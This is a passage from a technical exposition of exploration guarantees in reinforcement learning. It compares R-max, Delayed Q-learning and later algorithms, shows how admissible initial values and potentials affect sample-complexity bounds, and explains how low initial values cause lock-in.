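Strehl and Littman prove the lemma the same way, but with the general limit on values, the maximum reward divided by 1 − γ, in place of Vmax. By the lemma, small model errors have a limited effect on values, but the effect grows with the planning horizon. With γ = 0.9 and Vmax = 10, errors of α = β = 0.001 can change a value by (0.001 + 0.009)/0.1 = 0.1. Values in M_K can be as high as 2Vmax when Vmax is below 1/(1 − γ), which changes only the constants.

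Standard bounds on sampling error then determine m. With probability at least 1 − δ′, the average of m rewards between 0 and 1 is within √(ln(2/δ′)/(2m)) of the true mean. The corresponding limit for the summed error in the transition probabilities is

√(2 × (ln(2^S − 2) + ln(1/δ′))/m).

There are 2^S − 2 ways to choose some but not all of the S states, and the estimated probability of landing in each such group has to be about right. The logarithm of this number is roughly 0.69 × S, so m has to grow with the number of states. To make all 2SA estimates reliable at once, Strehl and colleagues set δ′ = δ/(2SA). They conclude that it is enough to choose m proportional to

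Vmax² × (S + ln(SA/δ)) / (ε²(1 − γ)²).

Halving Vmax therefore cuts the required number of samples to about a quarter.

For 100 states, 4 actions, δ = 0.05 and errors of at most 0.001, the two formulas require about 5 million samples of each pair for the rewards and about 158 million for the transitions. Strehl and Littman tested R-max with a range of values for m on two small problems. In RiverSwim, a learner has to swim upstream through six states to reach a large reward, and R-max collected the most reward over 5,000 steps with m = 16. In SixArms, where each of six actions leads to a different payoff with a different probability, the best value was m = 6. Low values of m made R-max settle on a suboptimal policy too early, and high values made it try clearly bad actions too many times. People who use R-max in practice therefore choose values of m far below what the proof requires, and the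 guarantee does not cover those values.

Part of the requirement comes from the method of proof. Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, point out that the estimates only have to be accurate for the value functions that arise during the run, not for every possible one. In Mormax, their variant of R-max, the number of samples needed per batch grows only logarithmically with S, but the algorithm has to keep collecting fresh batches and re-estimating known pairs.

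The sampling bounds assume independent samples, but a learner's actions and past outcomes influence which samples it gets. Strehl and Littman illustrate the problem with three states and one action. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability, and state 3 leads only to itself. A learner that has left state 2 ten times must have returned to state 1 the first nine times, so it estimates the chance of returning at 0.9 or 1, when the true chance is 0.5. However, the learner has only a 1 in 512 chance of leaving state 2 ten times. Strehl and Littman prove that a learner is never more likely to see a particular sequence of m outcomes than someone who draws m independent samples, so the bounds still hold.

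Szita and Szepesvári object that earlier versions of such sampling lemmas ignored pairs that the learner never tries m times. This omission does not seem to weaken the argument for R-max, because such a pair stays unknown and the planner never uses its incomplete estimates.

Accuracy also depends on the planner. An error of order ε(1 − γ) in the planned values is small enough, by Singh and Yee's result, and achieving it takes little computation. For γ = 0.9, reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 23 more sweeps.

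### Where the proof uses admissibility

Optimism remains to be checked. Let ε₁ be a limit on the planner's error and also on the difference that sampling errors can make to any policy's value. The argument has three links:

V_t(s) ≥ (optimal value of s in the learner's model) − ε₁
≥ (optimal value of s in M_K) − 2ε₁
≥ V*(s) − 2ε₁.

The first inequality depends on the planner and the second on m. Only the third requires an admissible U, and no other step in the proof of the guarantee relies directly on U(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a).

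A policy that is optimal in the real environment is worth at least V* in M_K. While it stays among known pairs, it receives the same rewards in M_K as in the real environment. If it reaches an unknown pair (s,a), M_K gives it U(s,a), which is at least the Q*(s,a) it would receive from there in the real environment. The best policy for M_K is worth at least as much as this policy, and therefore at least V*. Setting ε₁ = ε/2 gives the optimism condition.

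Strehl and colleagues justify this step in one sentence, which describes the imaginary states in M_K as maximally rewarding. That description is literally true only when every unknown state-action pair starts at the maximum possible value. For a lower U, the inequality U(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a) justifies the step instead.

The argument uses the inequality only for actions that the optimal policy takes. In the two-state example, it would still hold with U = 0 for left and wait, provided that U is at least 4.5 for right and at least 5 for the action in G. These values would not satisfy the 2006 version of the theorem, which required optimism for every state-action pair, whereas the 2009 version requires it only for the highest value in each state. The weaker requirement helps a designer little, since the designer usually does not know which action is best and has to keep all the estimates high enough.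 It makes no difference for a potential, because Φ(s) is the initial value of every action in s, including the best one, and so has to be at least V*(s) under both versions.

If U is too low, the learner still builds an accurate model and still stops exploring after a limited number of visits. Its policy is near-optimal in M_K, but the best policy in M_K may be poor in the real environment.

All three conditions hold with admissible values. Substituting m × S × A for ζ gives a polynomial limit on the number of poor steps, so R-max with an admissible potential is PAC-MDP.

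### What the guarantee does not cover

The theorem compares the learner with the best it could do from its current state, even if an earlier mistake brought it there. Suppose state s in the two-state example has a fourth action, jump, that leads to a pit where every reward is zero forever. A learner that jumps loses everything it could have earned afterwards. But V* is zero in the pit, so every policy there is optimal and no later step counts as poor. Jumping adds at most five poor steps to the count, one for each state-action pair outside the pit.

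Strehl and Littman explain that the measure has to work this way because the first action can lead irreversibly to either a rich or a poor part of the environment. A learner without prior knowledge can only guess which action to take, so no algorithm could promise a near-optimal return from the starting state. Claude-Nicolas Fiechter's earlier definition avoided this problem by letting the learner return to a fixed start state, but many real tasks have no such reset.

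An admissible potential does little to prevent such accidents, even if the designer knows about the pit and gives it a potential of zero. The learner jumps from s, where every untried action starts at Φ(s), and admissibility requires Φ(s) to be at least 4.5. If the designer sets Φ(s) to 4.6 to leave a margin, the values of left, wait and right all fall below 4.6 once the learner has tried them, and it is then certain to jump. A table of initial values can prevent this because it can give each action in s its own value. Q*(s, jump) is zero, so U(s, jump) = 0 is admissible, and with that value the learner never jumps.

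The guarantee also concerns expected values, not the rewards the learner receives. To connect the two, Strehl and Littman define the loss at a time step as V* of the current state minus the discounted reward the learner then collects until the end of the run. They prove that a learner with low sample complexity also has a low average loss if the run is long enough. Each poor step can add at most about 1/(1 − γ) to the total loss, so a fixed number of them raises the average less as the run gets longer. The comparison is still with V* of the current state, so a learner in the pit has no loss there either.

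The learner also does not have to know when it has become near-optimal. Strehl and Littman regard this as reasonable when only behaviour matters, but recommend a different measure for tasks with separate periods for learning and acting. An operator cannot use the theorem to determine when a robot has finished exploring, because some unknown state-action pairs may be reachable only through rare transitions.

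The guarantee can also allow poor behaviour for too long to be useful. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) criticises PAC-MDP methods for aiming at near-optimal behaviour after a relatively long period of exploration, when practical applications need satisfactory behaviour soon, and relaxes the PAC-MDP conditions to allow this. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) gives upper and lower bounds for finite MDPs that match up to logarithmic factors, so in the worst case no better proof or algorithm can shorten the period much below that upper bound.

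The result for R-max assumes a finite table of states that the learner can recognise when it returns to them. A robot that treats every camera image as a separate state might never see the same one twice, so none of its state-action pairs would become known. Theorem 10 is more general because it does not require the learner to store its values in a table. Strehl and colleagues report that similar proofs work for some environments with continuous states, such as those with linear dynamics. There, the learner can use what it observes in one state to predict what happens in others, so it does not have to try every action m times in every state.

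## How much exploration a good potential saves

R-max is already PAC-MDP when every initial value is 1/(1 − γ), so a more informative admissible potential is useful only if it reduces the number of poor steps. Strehl and colleagues included such prior knowledge in their bounds for R-max and for Delayed Q-learning, a model-free algorithm, and the two algorithms benefit from it in different ways.

### What the R-max bound gains

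Without prior knowledge, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, R-max takes at most

S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)

poor steps. With admissible initial values the limit becomes

Vmax³ × S × N / (ε³(1 − γ)³),

where N is the number of state-action pairs with U(s,a) ≥ V*(s) − ε.

The factors come from the proof in the previous section. R-max tries each of the N pairs at most m times, and m grows in proportion to Vmax² × S/(ε²(1 − γ)²). Each try may take up to about Vmax/(ε(1 − γ)) poor steps. Setting N = SA and Vmax = 1/(1 − γ) recovers the first formula.

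R-max never tries the pairs outside this set as long as its estimates are accurate, which they are with high probability. The optimism condition ensures that some action in s always has a current value of at least V*(s) − ε. An untried pair keeps its initial value, so if that value is below V*(s) − ε, another action always has a higher current value. Because the threshold depends on V*(s), the value of the best action in the state, an initial value can be far from the action's own Q*(s,a) and still rule the action out. For example, if V*(s) = 5, Q*(s,a) = 1 and ε < 1, an initial value of 4 is enough to keep R-max from ever trying a.

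The best action in each state always belongs to the set, because admissibility requires its initial value to be at least V*(s). N is therefore between S and SA, so even perfect estimates can reduce it by at most a factor of A. Vmax can matter more because the bound contains its cube. Halving Vmax divides the bound by 8, with a factor of 4 from the smaller m and a factor of 2 from fewer poor steps per try.

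For an environment with 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the first formula gives 4 × 10¹³. If the designer knows that no state is worth more than 5, rather than 10, this falls to 5 × 10¹². If the designer can also rule out all but one action in every state, it falls to 1.25 × 10¹². These figures are useful only for comparison, since the formulas omit constants and describe the worst case.

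Knowledge about transitions can help too. Strehl and colleagues point out that the separate factor S disappears if each action has at most a fixed number of possible next states. This is true of most mazes, where a move can only end in a neighbouring square or leave the learner where it was.

### States or state-action pairs

An admissible potential starts every action in state s at Φ(s) ≥ V*(s), so every state-action pair counts towards N, and N equals SA however accurate the potential is. The proven saving for R-max can therefore come only from a smaller Vmax, which must be at least the highest potential in any state. A potential that is exact in 99 states and 10 in the hundredth has the same bound as a potential of 10 in every state.

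In the two-state example with ε = 0.1, the threshold in s is 4.5 − 0.1 = 4.4. The value U(s,wait) = 4.2 is admissible because it is above the true value of waiting, 4.05. It is also below the threshold, so the learner never waits. The exact potential Φ(s) = 4.5 puts waiting above the threshold. With m = 1 the difference is one step, but in a noisy version with m = 1,000 it could be 1,000 steps.

Left is harder to rule out, because its initial value would have to lie between 4.3 and 4.4. No admissible estimate can rule out an action whose value is within ε of the best action's, but taking such an action once and then acting optimally loses at most ε.

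A designer who knows something about what the actions do can turn a potential into a separate value for each action. This value is the highest reward the action could give plus γ times the highest potential among the states it could lead to. It is admissible because neither part is an underestimate. If the designer knows that waiting gives no reward and leaves the learner in s, the exact potential gives waiting a value of 0 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05.

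These more detailed values require extra computation. With a uniform value of 1/(1 − γ), R-max can wait to replan until it has tried every action in a state m times, so it replans at most S times instead of SA times.

### Delayed Q-learning

Delayed Q-learning was the first model-free algorithm with a proof that it is PAC-MDP. It keeps a table of Q-values that start at U(s,a), and it always takes the action with the highest value. Unlike ordinary Q-learning, it changes an entry only after collecting a batch of m samples for that pair:

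1. After each try of a in s, it records r + γ max Q(s′,a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
2. After m tries, it averages these numbers. If Q(s,a) exceeds the average by at least 2ε₁, where ε₁ is a small constant, it lowers Q(s,a) to the average plus ε₁. Otherwise it leaves the entry alone.
3. If the entry stays the same and no other entry has changed since the batch began, the learner stops sampling the pair until some other entry changes.

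Without prior knowledge, the bound is SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸). With admissible initial values it is

Vmax³ × Σ [U(s,a) − V*(s)]₊ / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁴),

summed over all pairs, where [x]₊ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

The sum appears because every change lowers an entry by at least ε₁. An entry that starts at U(s,a) can change only about (U(s,a) − V*(s))/ε₁ times before it falls below V*(s). The learner then never takes that action again, because the entry for the best action in s stays at V*(s) or above. Lowering U(s,a) toward V*(s) therefore reduces the number of batches the learner may need.

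R-max stops sampling a pair after m tries whatever the pair's initial value, so lowering that value reduces the bound only if doing so takes it below the threshold or lowers Vmax. In the two-state example, reducing U(s,wait) from 10 to 4.41 leaves N unchanged, but reducing it further to 4.39 removes the pair. For Delayed Q-learning, by contrast, the same pair's contribution to the sum falls steadily from 5.5 to 0 as its initial value drops from 10 to 4.5.

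A potential that depends only on the state can therefore lower the sample-complexity bound for Delayed Q-learning even if Vmax stays the same. The next table compares several potentials in the two-state example with ε = 0.1, giving each bound as a fraction of its value in the first row.

| Initial values | Vmax | N | R-max bound | Sum | Delayed Q-learning bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for every pair | 10 | 4 | 1 | 21.5 | 1 |
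| 5 for every pair | 5 | 4 | 1/8 | 1.5 | 1/115 |
| Φ(s) = 4.5, Φ(G) = 5 | 5 | 4 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| the same, but U(s,wait) = 4.2 | 5 | 3 | 3/32 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros cannot be right. With Φ(s) = 4.5, the learner may well try left first, as R-max did in the earlier run. Its m samples average 4.3, so it lowers the entry, although the formula allows no changes. The lemma behind the formula does not count the final change, which takes an entry below V*(s). Allowing one more change per pair corrects the count. For an exact state potential, the bound is then of order Vmax³ × SA/(ε³(1 − γ)³), still smaller than the R-max bound by a factor of S.

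Without prior knowledge, neither algorithm always has the better bound. The R-max bound grows more slowly than the Delayed Q-learning bound with 1/ε and 1/(1 − γ), but faster with the number of states. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the R-max formula gives the lower bound up to 1,000 states.

### Regions that are not worth visiting

R-max may save much more exploration with a state potential than its bound suggests, because it may never return to whole regions of the environment. The 2009 theorem does not include this saving, and the argument for it is informal.

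N counts every state-action pair the learner might try if it were already in that state, whether or not it would go there. At every state s, the learner takes an action with a current value of at least V*(s) − ε. If every planned route into a region is worth less than that, the learner does not set out for the region from s, even though each pair inside it counts towards N. A* leaves some cities unexamined for much the same reason.

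At the earlier junction, a potential of 5 is one step away and a potential of 8 is three steps away in the other direction. Suppose the far state really is worth 8, so the junction is worth 5.83, and a wing of 50 states with no rewards and no potential above 5 lies behind the near state. Any plan that enters the wing is worth at most 4.5, so once the learner knows where the junction's actions lead, it has no reason to go there. Plain R-max values an unknown action n steps away at 10 × 0.9ⁿ, which is more than 5.83 for n up to 5. It therefore explores every state in the wing within five steps of the junction and tries every action there m times.

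The potential does not keep the learner out of the wing entirely. It does not distinguish between the untried actions at the junction, so the learner may take the one that leads to the near state up to m times. On each visit, the learner must also choose an action in the near state, where the untried actions again look at least as good as the best action, and some of them may lead further into the wing. Setting a low enough initial value for the action that leads from the junction towards the wing would prevent these visits.

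A worst-case bound cannot include this kind of saving without further assumptions, because some environments move the learner to random states whatever it does. Bounds that adapt to the particular environment can include it. *Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (2023) discusses such a bound for tasks with fixed-length episodes. A state-action pair adds little to this bound if every policy that visits it is far from optimal. That setting has no potential, so the learner has to find out from its own data which policies are poor.

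### How much exploration is unavoidable

Strehl and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any learner that meets two conditions, some environment forces it to take at least on the order of

SA/ε² × ln(S/δ)

poor steps. That environment consists of many separate choices. In each decision state, one safe action always pays 0.5 + ε. Each of the other actions pays 1 with probability 0.5 and nothing otherwise, except that one of them may pay with probability 0.5 + 2ε. After every choice the learner passes through a dummy state and lands in a random decision state.

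To find out whether a better action exists, the learner must distinguish a fair coin from a slightly biased one, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tries. It has to do this for each action in each state, because it can't learn about one state from results in another. The logarithm of S appears because the learner has to be right in all the states at once.

The two conditions are that the learner's policy is deterministic and that it changes only in the state just visited. R-max does not meet the second condition, since replanning can change its choice of action anywhere. Strehl and colleagues expected the result to hold without either condition, and *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* later proved a stronger bound for all policies, of order

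SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) × ln(1/δ).

Its hard environment has one decision state, where one action is slightly more likely than the others to lead to a long run of rewards. Before each decision, the learner spends about 1/(1 − γ) steps in a waiting state where its actions have no effect. Under sample complexity, whether a step counts as poor depends on everything the learner will do from then on, so all the waiting steps count as poor if the learner is going to choose wrongly. The waiting state thus adds a factor of 1/(1 − γ).

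Even with a perfect state potential, V*, a learner in this environment still has to find the better action by trial, because by symmetry each state's optimal value is the same whichever action is better. Exact values for state-action pairs would identify that action immediately.

### Later bounds

For the environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the stronger lower bound is 4 × 10⁷, about a million times less than the R-max bound. Most later work has narrowed this gap with better algorithms and proofs for learners without prior estimates.

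Szita and Szepesvári made the first large advance with Mormax, a variant of R-max that keeps collecting fresh batches of samples. Its bound is SA × Vmax²/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴), which grows only linearly with the number of states. Prior knowledge affects the bound only through Vmax, and halving Vmax divides the bound by 4. The initial model gives every untried state-action pair the value Vmax, and neither the algorithm nor the proof allows separate estimates for different pairs.

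*PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* reduced the dependence on 1/(1 − γ) by taking variance into account. In its illustration, an error of x in the estimate of p, the probability of staying in a state, shifts that state's value by about x/(1 − γ)², so the value is accurate to within ε only if x is below ε(1 − γ)². A standard sampling bound that ignores variance then requires on the order of 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴) samples. But p is greater than γ here, so the variance p(1 − p) is less than 1 − γ, and a bound that uses the variance saves one factor of 1/(1 − γ). The resulting upper bound matches the lower bound only if each action has at most two possible next states and the learner knows which two they are. Without that assumption, the upper bound grows by a factor of S.

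Model-free algorithms improved as well. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP*, constructed an environment where Delayed Q-learning needs at least on the order of 1/ε³ steps, so its poor dependence on ε is at least partly due to the algorithm itself. They achieved 1/ε² by adding an exploration bonus to Q-learning. Zhang, Zhou and Ji (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the dependence on 1/(1 − γ) and gave a second algorithm that matches the lower bound for very small ε. The algorithms in both papers start every Q-value at 1/(1 − γ).

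The best current upper bound among these results is by Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*. Their learner plans with a mixture of its estimated rewards and a measure of its own uncertainty, and gives the uncertainty more weight for unfamiliar pairs. The bound is

SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) + S²A/(ε(1 − γ)²).

The first term is the lower bound, and it is larger than the second when ε is below 1/(S(1 − γ)). Zhang and colleagues had already matched the lower bound without a simulator for sufficiently small ε, although Ma and Lee describe their algorithm as the first to do so. Ma and Lee's range of ε is explicit and much easier to meet.

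The table below gives the formulas' values for the environment with 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, again omitting constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Bound without prior knowledge | Example | Prior knowledge in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed Q-learning | SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸) | 4 × 10¹⁴ | Vmax and the sum of [U − V*]₊ |
| R-max | S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) | 4 × 10¹³ | Vmax and N |
| Mormax (2010) | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)⁶) | 4 × 10¹⁰ | Vmax |
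| 2012 algorithm, any number of next states | S²A/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | 4 × 10⁹ | none |
| Dong and colleagues (2019) | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)⁷) | 4 × 10¹¹ | none |
| Zhang and colleagues (2020), any ε | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)^5.5) | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | none |
| Ma and Lee (2025) | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) + S²A/(ε(1 − γ)²) | 8 × 10⁷ | none in this version |
| Lower bound (2012) | SA/(ε²(1 − γ)³) | 4 × 10⁷ | none |

In the example, ε is exactly 1/(S(1 − γ)), so the two terms in Ma and Lee's bound are equal and the total is twice the lower bound. The lower bound has not changed since 2012. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a lower bound with the same rate, both for learners that can query a simulator and for those that must collect their own data. For tasks with episodes of H steps, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives SAH³/ε² as the best possible rate, which existing algorithms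 achieve up to logarithmic factors.

Ma and Lee also prove a version of their bound for a learner that starts from a probability distribution over possible rewards and transitions, and a well-chosen distribution can tighten the bound. An admissible potential contains no such distribution, only an upper limit on the value of each state. Of the bounds in the table, only the two from 2009 take separate value estimates into account. Better algorithms have lowered the bounds far more than good estimates do in the 2009 formulas. In the example, R-max with Vmax = 5 and only one action left in each state still has a bound more than 10,000 times that of Ma and Lee's learner without any prior knowledge.

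## What happens when the potential is too low

The savings in the 2009 bounds all depend on the initial values being admissible. A designer may set them too low by mistake, or lower them deliberately because that would reduce exploration further. Values that are too low can cause *lock-in*, where the learner keeps a suboptimal policy forever because it estimates that every untried alternative is worse. In *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, Lim and DeJong call this problem "sticking", an older term that they credit to a 1990 work by Kaelbling.

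### Lock-in step by step

In the two-state example, γ = 0.9, m = 1 and ties are broken in the order left, wait, right. Suppose the designer sets Φ(s) = 2, although V*(s) is 4.5.

1. All three actions in s start at 2, so the learner goes left and receives 0.25.
2. Left is now known, and the planner recomputes its value. Going left once more and then trying something new is worth 0.25 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.05. Going left forever is worth 2.5, so the value of left becomes 2.5.
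3. Wait and right still stand at 2, so the learner goes left again. It discards the observation because left is already known, and none of its values change.

Every later step repeats the third, so the learner stays 2 below optimal and its sample complexity is infinite for any ε below 2. It collects 0.25 per step while the optimal policy averages 0.475, so it loses about 225,000 in reward over a million steps.

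Now let the initial value in s be any number u. Once left is known, the learner tries another action only if

u > 0.25 + 0.9u, which means u > 2.5.

At exactly 2.5 the actions tie, and this tie-breaking rule selects left. The potential of G makes no difference, because G has only one action.

Values of u between 2.5 and 4.5 are inadmissible but harmless here. With u = 3, the value of left falls to 2.95 and that of wait to 2.7, so the learner goes right and discovers the cycle worth 4.5. Admissibility is therefore sufficient for the guarantee but not necessary. An underestimate causes harm only if an option the learner already knows looks better.

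A slight underestimate can even reduce the exploration needed. If u is 4 and the learner goes right first, the value of right rises to 4.5 and the learner never tries left or wait. With the exact potential, all three actions would still be tied at 4.5. But a designer can't deliberately choose a potential in the harmless range without knowing roughly what the learner will find first and the value of the best policy.

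Noise also makes the range less safe. Suppose going left gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, and the learner uses m = 16. It estimates the value of going left forever as ten times the average of its first 16 rewards, which may be well above 2.5.

| Initial value in s | Chance that the learner settles on left forever |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 4.5 or higher | 2.7% |

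The 2.7% in the last row is the chance that at least 8 of the 16 tries yield a reward. When that happens, the estimated value of going left is 5 or more. R-max never revises this estimate, so even a learner that starts at 10 and tries everything ends up going left. In this example, the exact potential is therefore as safe as plain R-max, but the value of 3 is no longer harmless.

### How much a low potential can cost

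Suppose that no initial value is too low by more than η, so that U(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a) − η for every state-action pair. Let M_K be the model that uses true data for known pairs and U(s,a) for unknown ones. The proof of the guarantee used admissibility only to show that the best policy in M_K is worth at least V*.

In M_K, the optimal policy now loses at most η when it reaches an unknown pair. Its path ends there, so this loss can occur only once, and the best policy in M_K is worth at least V*(s) − η. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so the learner's policy is within 4ε + η of optimal on all but a polynomial number of steps.

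Mann and Choe (2013), in *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Transferred Knowledge*, state the general theorem of Strehl and colleagues with a separate term for the shortfall in optimism, which is added to the final loss without being multiplied. An error of η in the reward of every known pair could increase the loss much more than a shortfall of the same size, because it would recur at each step and add up to η/(1 − γ), or 10η when γ = 0.9.

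In the two-state example, the loss can equal the limit. With Φ(s) = 2.5 and Φ(G) = 5, the largest underestimate is 2, for going right. The tie-breaking rule then keeps the learner on the left, and the learner loses exactly 2. For other values, the loss can be smaller than the limit. When u = 4, the limit is 0.5 and the learner loses nothing, and when u = 0, the limit is 4.5 and the learner still loses 2.

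A designer who believes a potential is accurate to within 0.5 can therefore add 0.5 to its value at every state, which makes it admissible but leads to more exploration. Leaving the potential unchanged avoids the extra exploration but risks a permanent loss of at most 0.5.

### Weaker conditions that are enough

The same argument works for any other policy π. If U(s,π(s)) is at least the value of π in every state s, then π is worth at least as much in M_K as in the real environment. The learner's policy is then at most 4ε worse than π, except on a polynomial number of steps. For example, a potential that equals the value of an existing controller may be too low to lead to the optimal policy, but this guarantee still holds with the controller as π.

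Mann and Choe use a condition of this kind. They call a table of initial values *α-weakly admissible* if every state has at least one action that

- is at most α worse than the best action, so Q*(s,a) ≥ V*(s) − α, and
- has an initial value of at least Q*(s,a).

All other initial values may be far too low, including that of the best action. A policy that always takes the protected actions loses at most α per step, so it loses at most α/(1 − γ) in total. Mann and Choe prove that Delayed Q-learning with such a table comes within ε + α/(1 − γ) of optimal on all but a polynomial number of steps. Low values also help, because the learner never tries an action whose initial value is far enough below V*(s). The more such actions there are, the smaller the bound on the number of exceptional steps.

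In the two-state example, suppose left starts at 4.4 and the other two actions in s start at 1. Left is 0.2 worse than right, so α = 0.2, and the limit on the loss is 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The learner goes left forever and loses exactly 2. The limit based on the largest underestimate is 3.5, because right starts 3.5 too low.

Weak admissibility is useful only for tables that distinguish between actions. A potential gives every action in s the same value, so if Φ(s) is at least the true value of one action within α of the best, then Φ(s) ≥ V*(s) − α. The earlier argument then limits the loss to α, which is a tighter bound than α/(1 − γ).

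Mann and Choe tested their condition on a simulated three-joint robot arm, with initial values from a simpler two-joint arm. Of the states the learner visited often, 4% had admissible values, another 66% had values that were only weakly admissible with α = 0.1, and the remaining 30% had values that were neither. The learner still reached a near-optimal policy much sooner than one without these values. In the weakly admissible states, it almost always chose an action within 0.1 of the best. At least in this task, then, the learner can do well even when the condition fails in many states, although Mann and Choe warn that a learner with a large α may never recover.

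Optimism can also fade before an action becomes known. R-max ignores its data on an action until the m-th try, whereas the V-MAX algorithm, which Rao and Whiteson (2012), in *V-MAX*, introduced, uses the data at once. After n of the m tries, it sets

Q(s,a) = (n/m) × [R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′)] + (1 − n/m) × Vmax.

The learner estimates an action's value from the results of its tries so far and assumes that the remaining tries will go perfectly. In the two-state example with m = 10, trying left once lowers its estimated value from 10 to 9.925. The learner then switches to another action, whereas R-max would go left ten times in a row.

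V-MAX is safe because its values only fall as data come in, and once a state-action pair has been tried m times, its value is computed from the same data that R-max would use. Until then, its value is never lower than the one the complete data will give. Rao and Whiteson prove the same bound on the number of poor steps as for R-max. In their experiments, which ran for 25,000 steps on two small problems, V-MAX collected far more reward than R-max and Mormax.

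The proof covers only the uniform value Vmax, but an admissible U(s,a) should be able to replace it. After n tries of a state-action pair, the sampling error is proportional to 1/√n and has weight n/m, so its contribution is proportional to √n/m. This contribution is largest when the pair becomes known at n = m, where it is proportional to 1/√m. If U(s,a) is too low, however, tempering does not help, because an action the learner never tries keeps its initial value.

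### Why policy invariance does not prevent lock-in

Lock-in is consistent with Ng and colleagues' theorem that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because the theorem applies to the whole shaped task and the learner knows only part of it.

With Φ(s) = 2 and Φ(G) = 5, going left has a shaped reward of 0.25 + 0.9 × 2 − 2 = 0.05, and going right has a shaped reward of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. In the shaped task, the optimal policy has value 4.5 − 2 = 2.5 from s and going left forever has value 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so going right is still better by 2.

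The shaped learner with W = 0 gives each untried action a value of 0. Once it has tried left, it values left at 0.5 and right at 0, so it goes left again. The shaping reward of 2.5 would make it switch immediately, but it receives that reward only if it goes right. If it kept W = Vmax = 10, the untried actions would be worth 10 in the shaped task, and it would try them.

### Learners that keep acting at random

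A learner that sometimes acts at random can collect the missing data without optimism. If the locked-in learner picks a random action on 10% of its steps, it goes right with probability 1/30 per step, so it first goes right after 30 steps on average. With m = 1, it learns the true value of right as soon as it has returned through G.

Recovery takes much longer if the learner has to take several unusual actions in a row. Suppose the better reward is at the end of a five-step corridor, where any action except moving forward sends the learner back to the start. If the learner prefers to turn back at each step, it would need about 25 million steps on average to reach the reward by chance.

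Lim and DeJong observed this kind of delay in a chain of states with a goal at each end, one with a reward of 10 and the other with a reward of 1. One action leads towards the better goal, with some risk of being sent back, and all the others lead towards the worse one. They ran Q-learning with 10% random actions from several sets of initial values. They report that both learners with low initial values soon settled on the worse goal and needed an extremely large number of trials to escape. Even a learner that acted entirely at random found the optimal policy sooner. In a similar chain with only one goal, the learner with low random initial values did slightly better than those with high ones, since there was no worse goal to settle on.

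Taking random actions at a constant rate also lowers performance permanently. In the two-state example, a learner that has the correct values but acts randomly 10% of the time achieves a value in s that stays about 0.12 below optimal. Its sample complexity is therefore infinite for any ε smaller than that gap.

### Losing optimism later

An admissible potential makes the learner optimistic at the start, but misleading data can still cause lock-in. If an action leads somewhere new with probability 0.01, it has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. With m = 100, R-max would then permanently model the action as having no effect. Rao and Whiteson point out that Mormax is especially vulnerable because it keeps collecting new batches of m samples, and any batch can be misleading. It therefore needs a larger m, which makes it explore more at the beginning.

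A few unlucky rewards can make Q-learning lose its optimism in the same way. Lim and DeJong prove that with admissible initial values and a small enough constant learning rate, the Q-values stay above Q* − ε with probability at least 1 − δ after each update. For γ = 0.9, Vmax = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their formula allows a learning rate of about 0.0000005, but they used 0.05 in their experiments.

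Other learners add an *exploration bonus* that shrinks as they try an action more often to that action's reward. *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) shows that the bonus must not shrink too fast. Kolter and Ng's algorithm uses a bonus of β/(1 + n), where β is a constant and n is the number of tries, including imaginary ones that represent prior beliefs. An earlier algorithm by Strehl and Littman uses β/√n.

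The difference matters because the error in an average also shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The comparison below shows the typical error (one standard deviation) and the two bonuses for an action that gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, with β = 1 and no imaginary tries.

| Tries | Typical error | 1/(1 + n) | 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0099 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

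The bonus that shrinks more slowly stays at twice the typical error. The other falls from a fifth of the typical error to a fiftieth, so it soon becomes too small to offset a run of unlucky samples.

Kolter and Ng prove that for any bonus that shrinks faster than 1/√n, there is an environment where, with probability above 0.15, the learner is more than some fixed amount below optimal on an unlimited number of steps. Their proof uses a choice between two actions, one with a random payoff and one with a known payoff slightly below the random one's average. After an unlucky run of payoffs, the random action looks worse even with its bonus. The learner then switches to the known payoff and gets no more data that could correct the mistake.

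Kolter and Ng's algorithm is therefore not PAC-MDP, and neither is the exact Bayesian policy it approximates. That policy maximises expected reward over a limited number of future steps, given a prior probability for each possible environment. Giving up on an action can be right by this standard, because further tries would lose more reward than they are likely to gain within those steps. Kolter and Ng prove that their algorithm is near-optimal in this Bayesian sense on all but a polynomial number of steps.

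### Initial values in neural networks

Deep reinforcement learning represents Q-values with a neural network, which outputs a value for every state even before training. Wiewiora showed that shaping is equivalent to adding Φ to the initial Q-values when they are stored in a table. This result doesn't cover networks, but it suggests that a network's arbitrary initial values also shift the effective potential.

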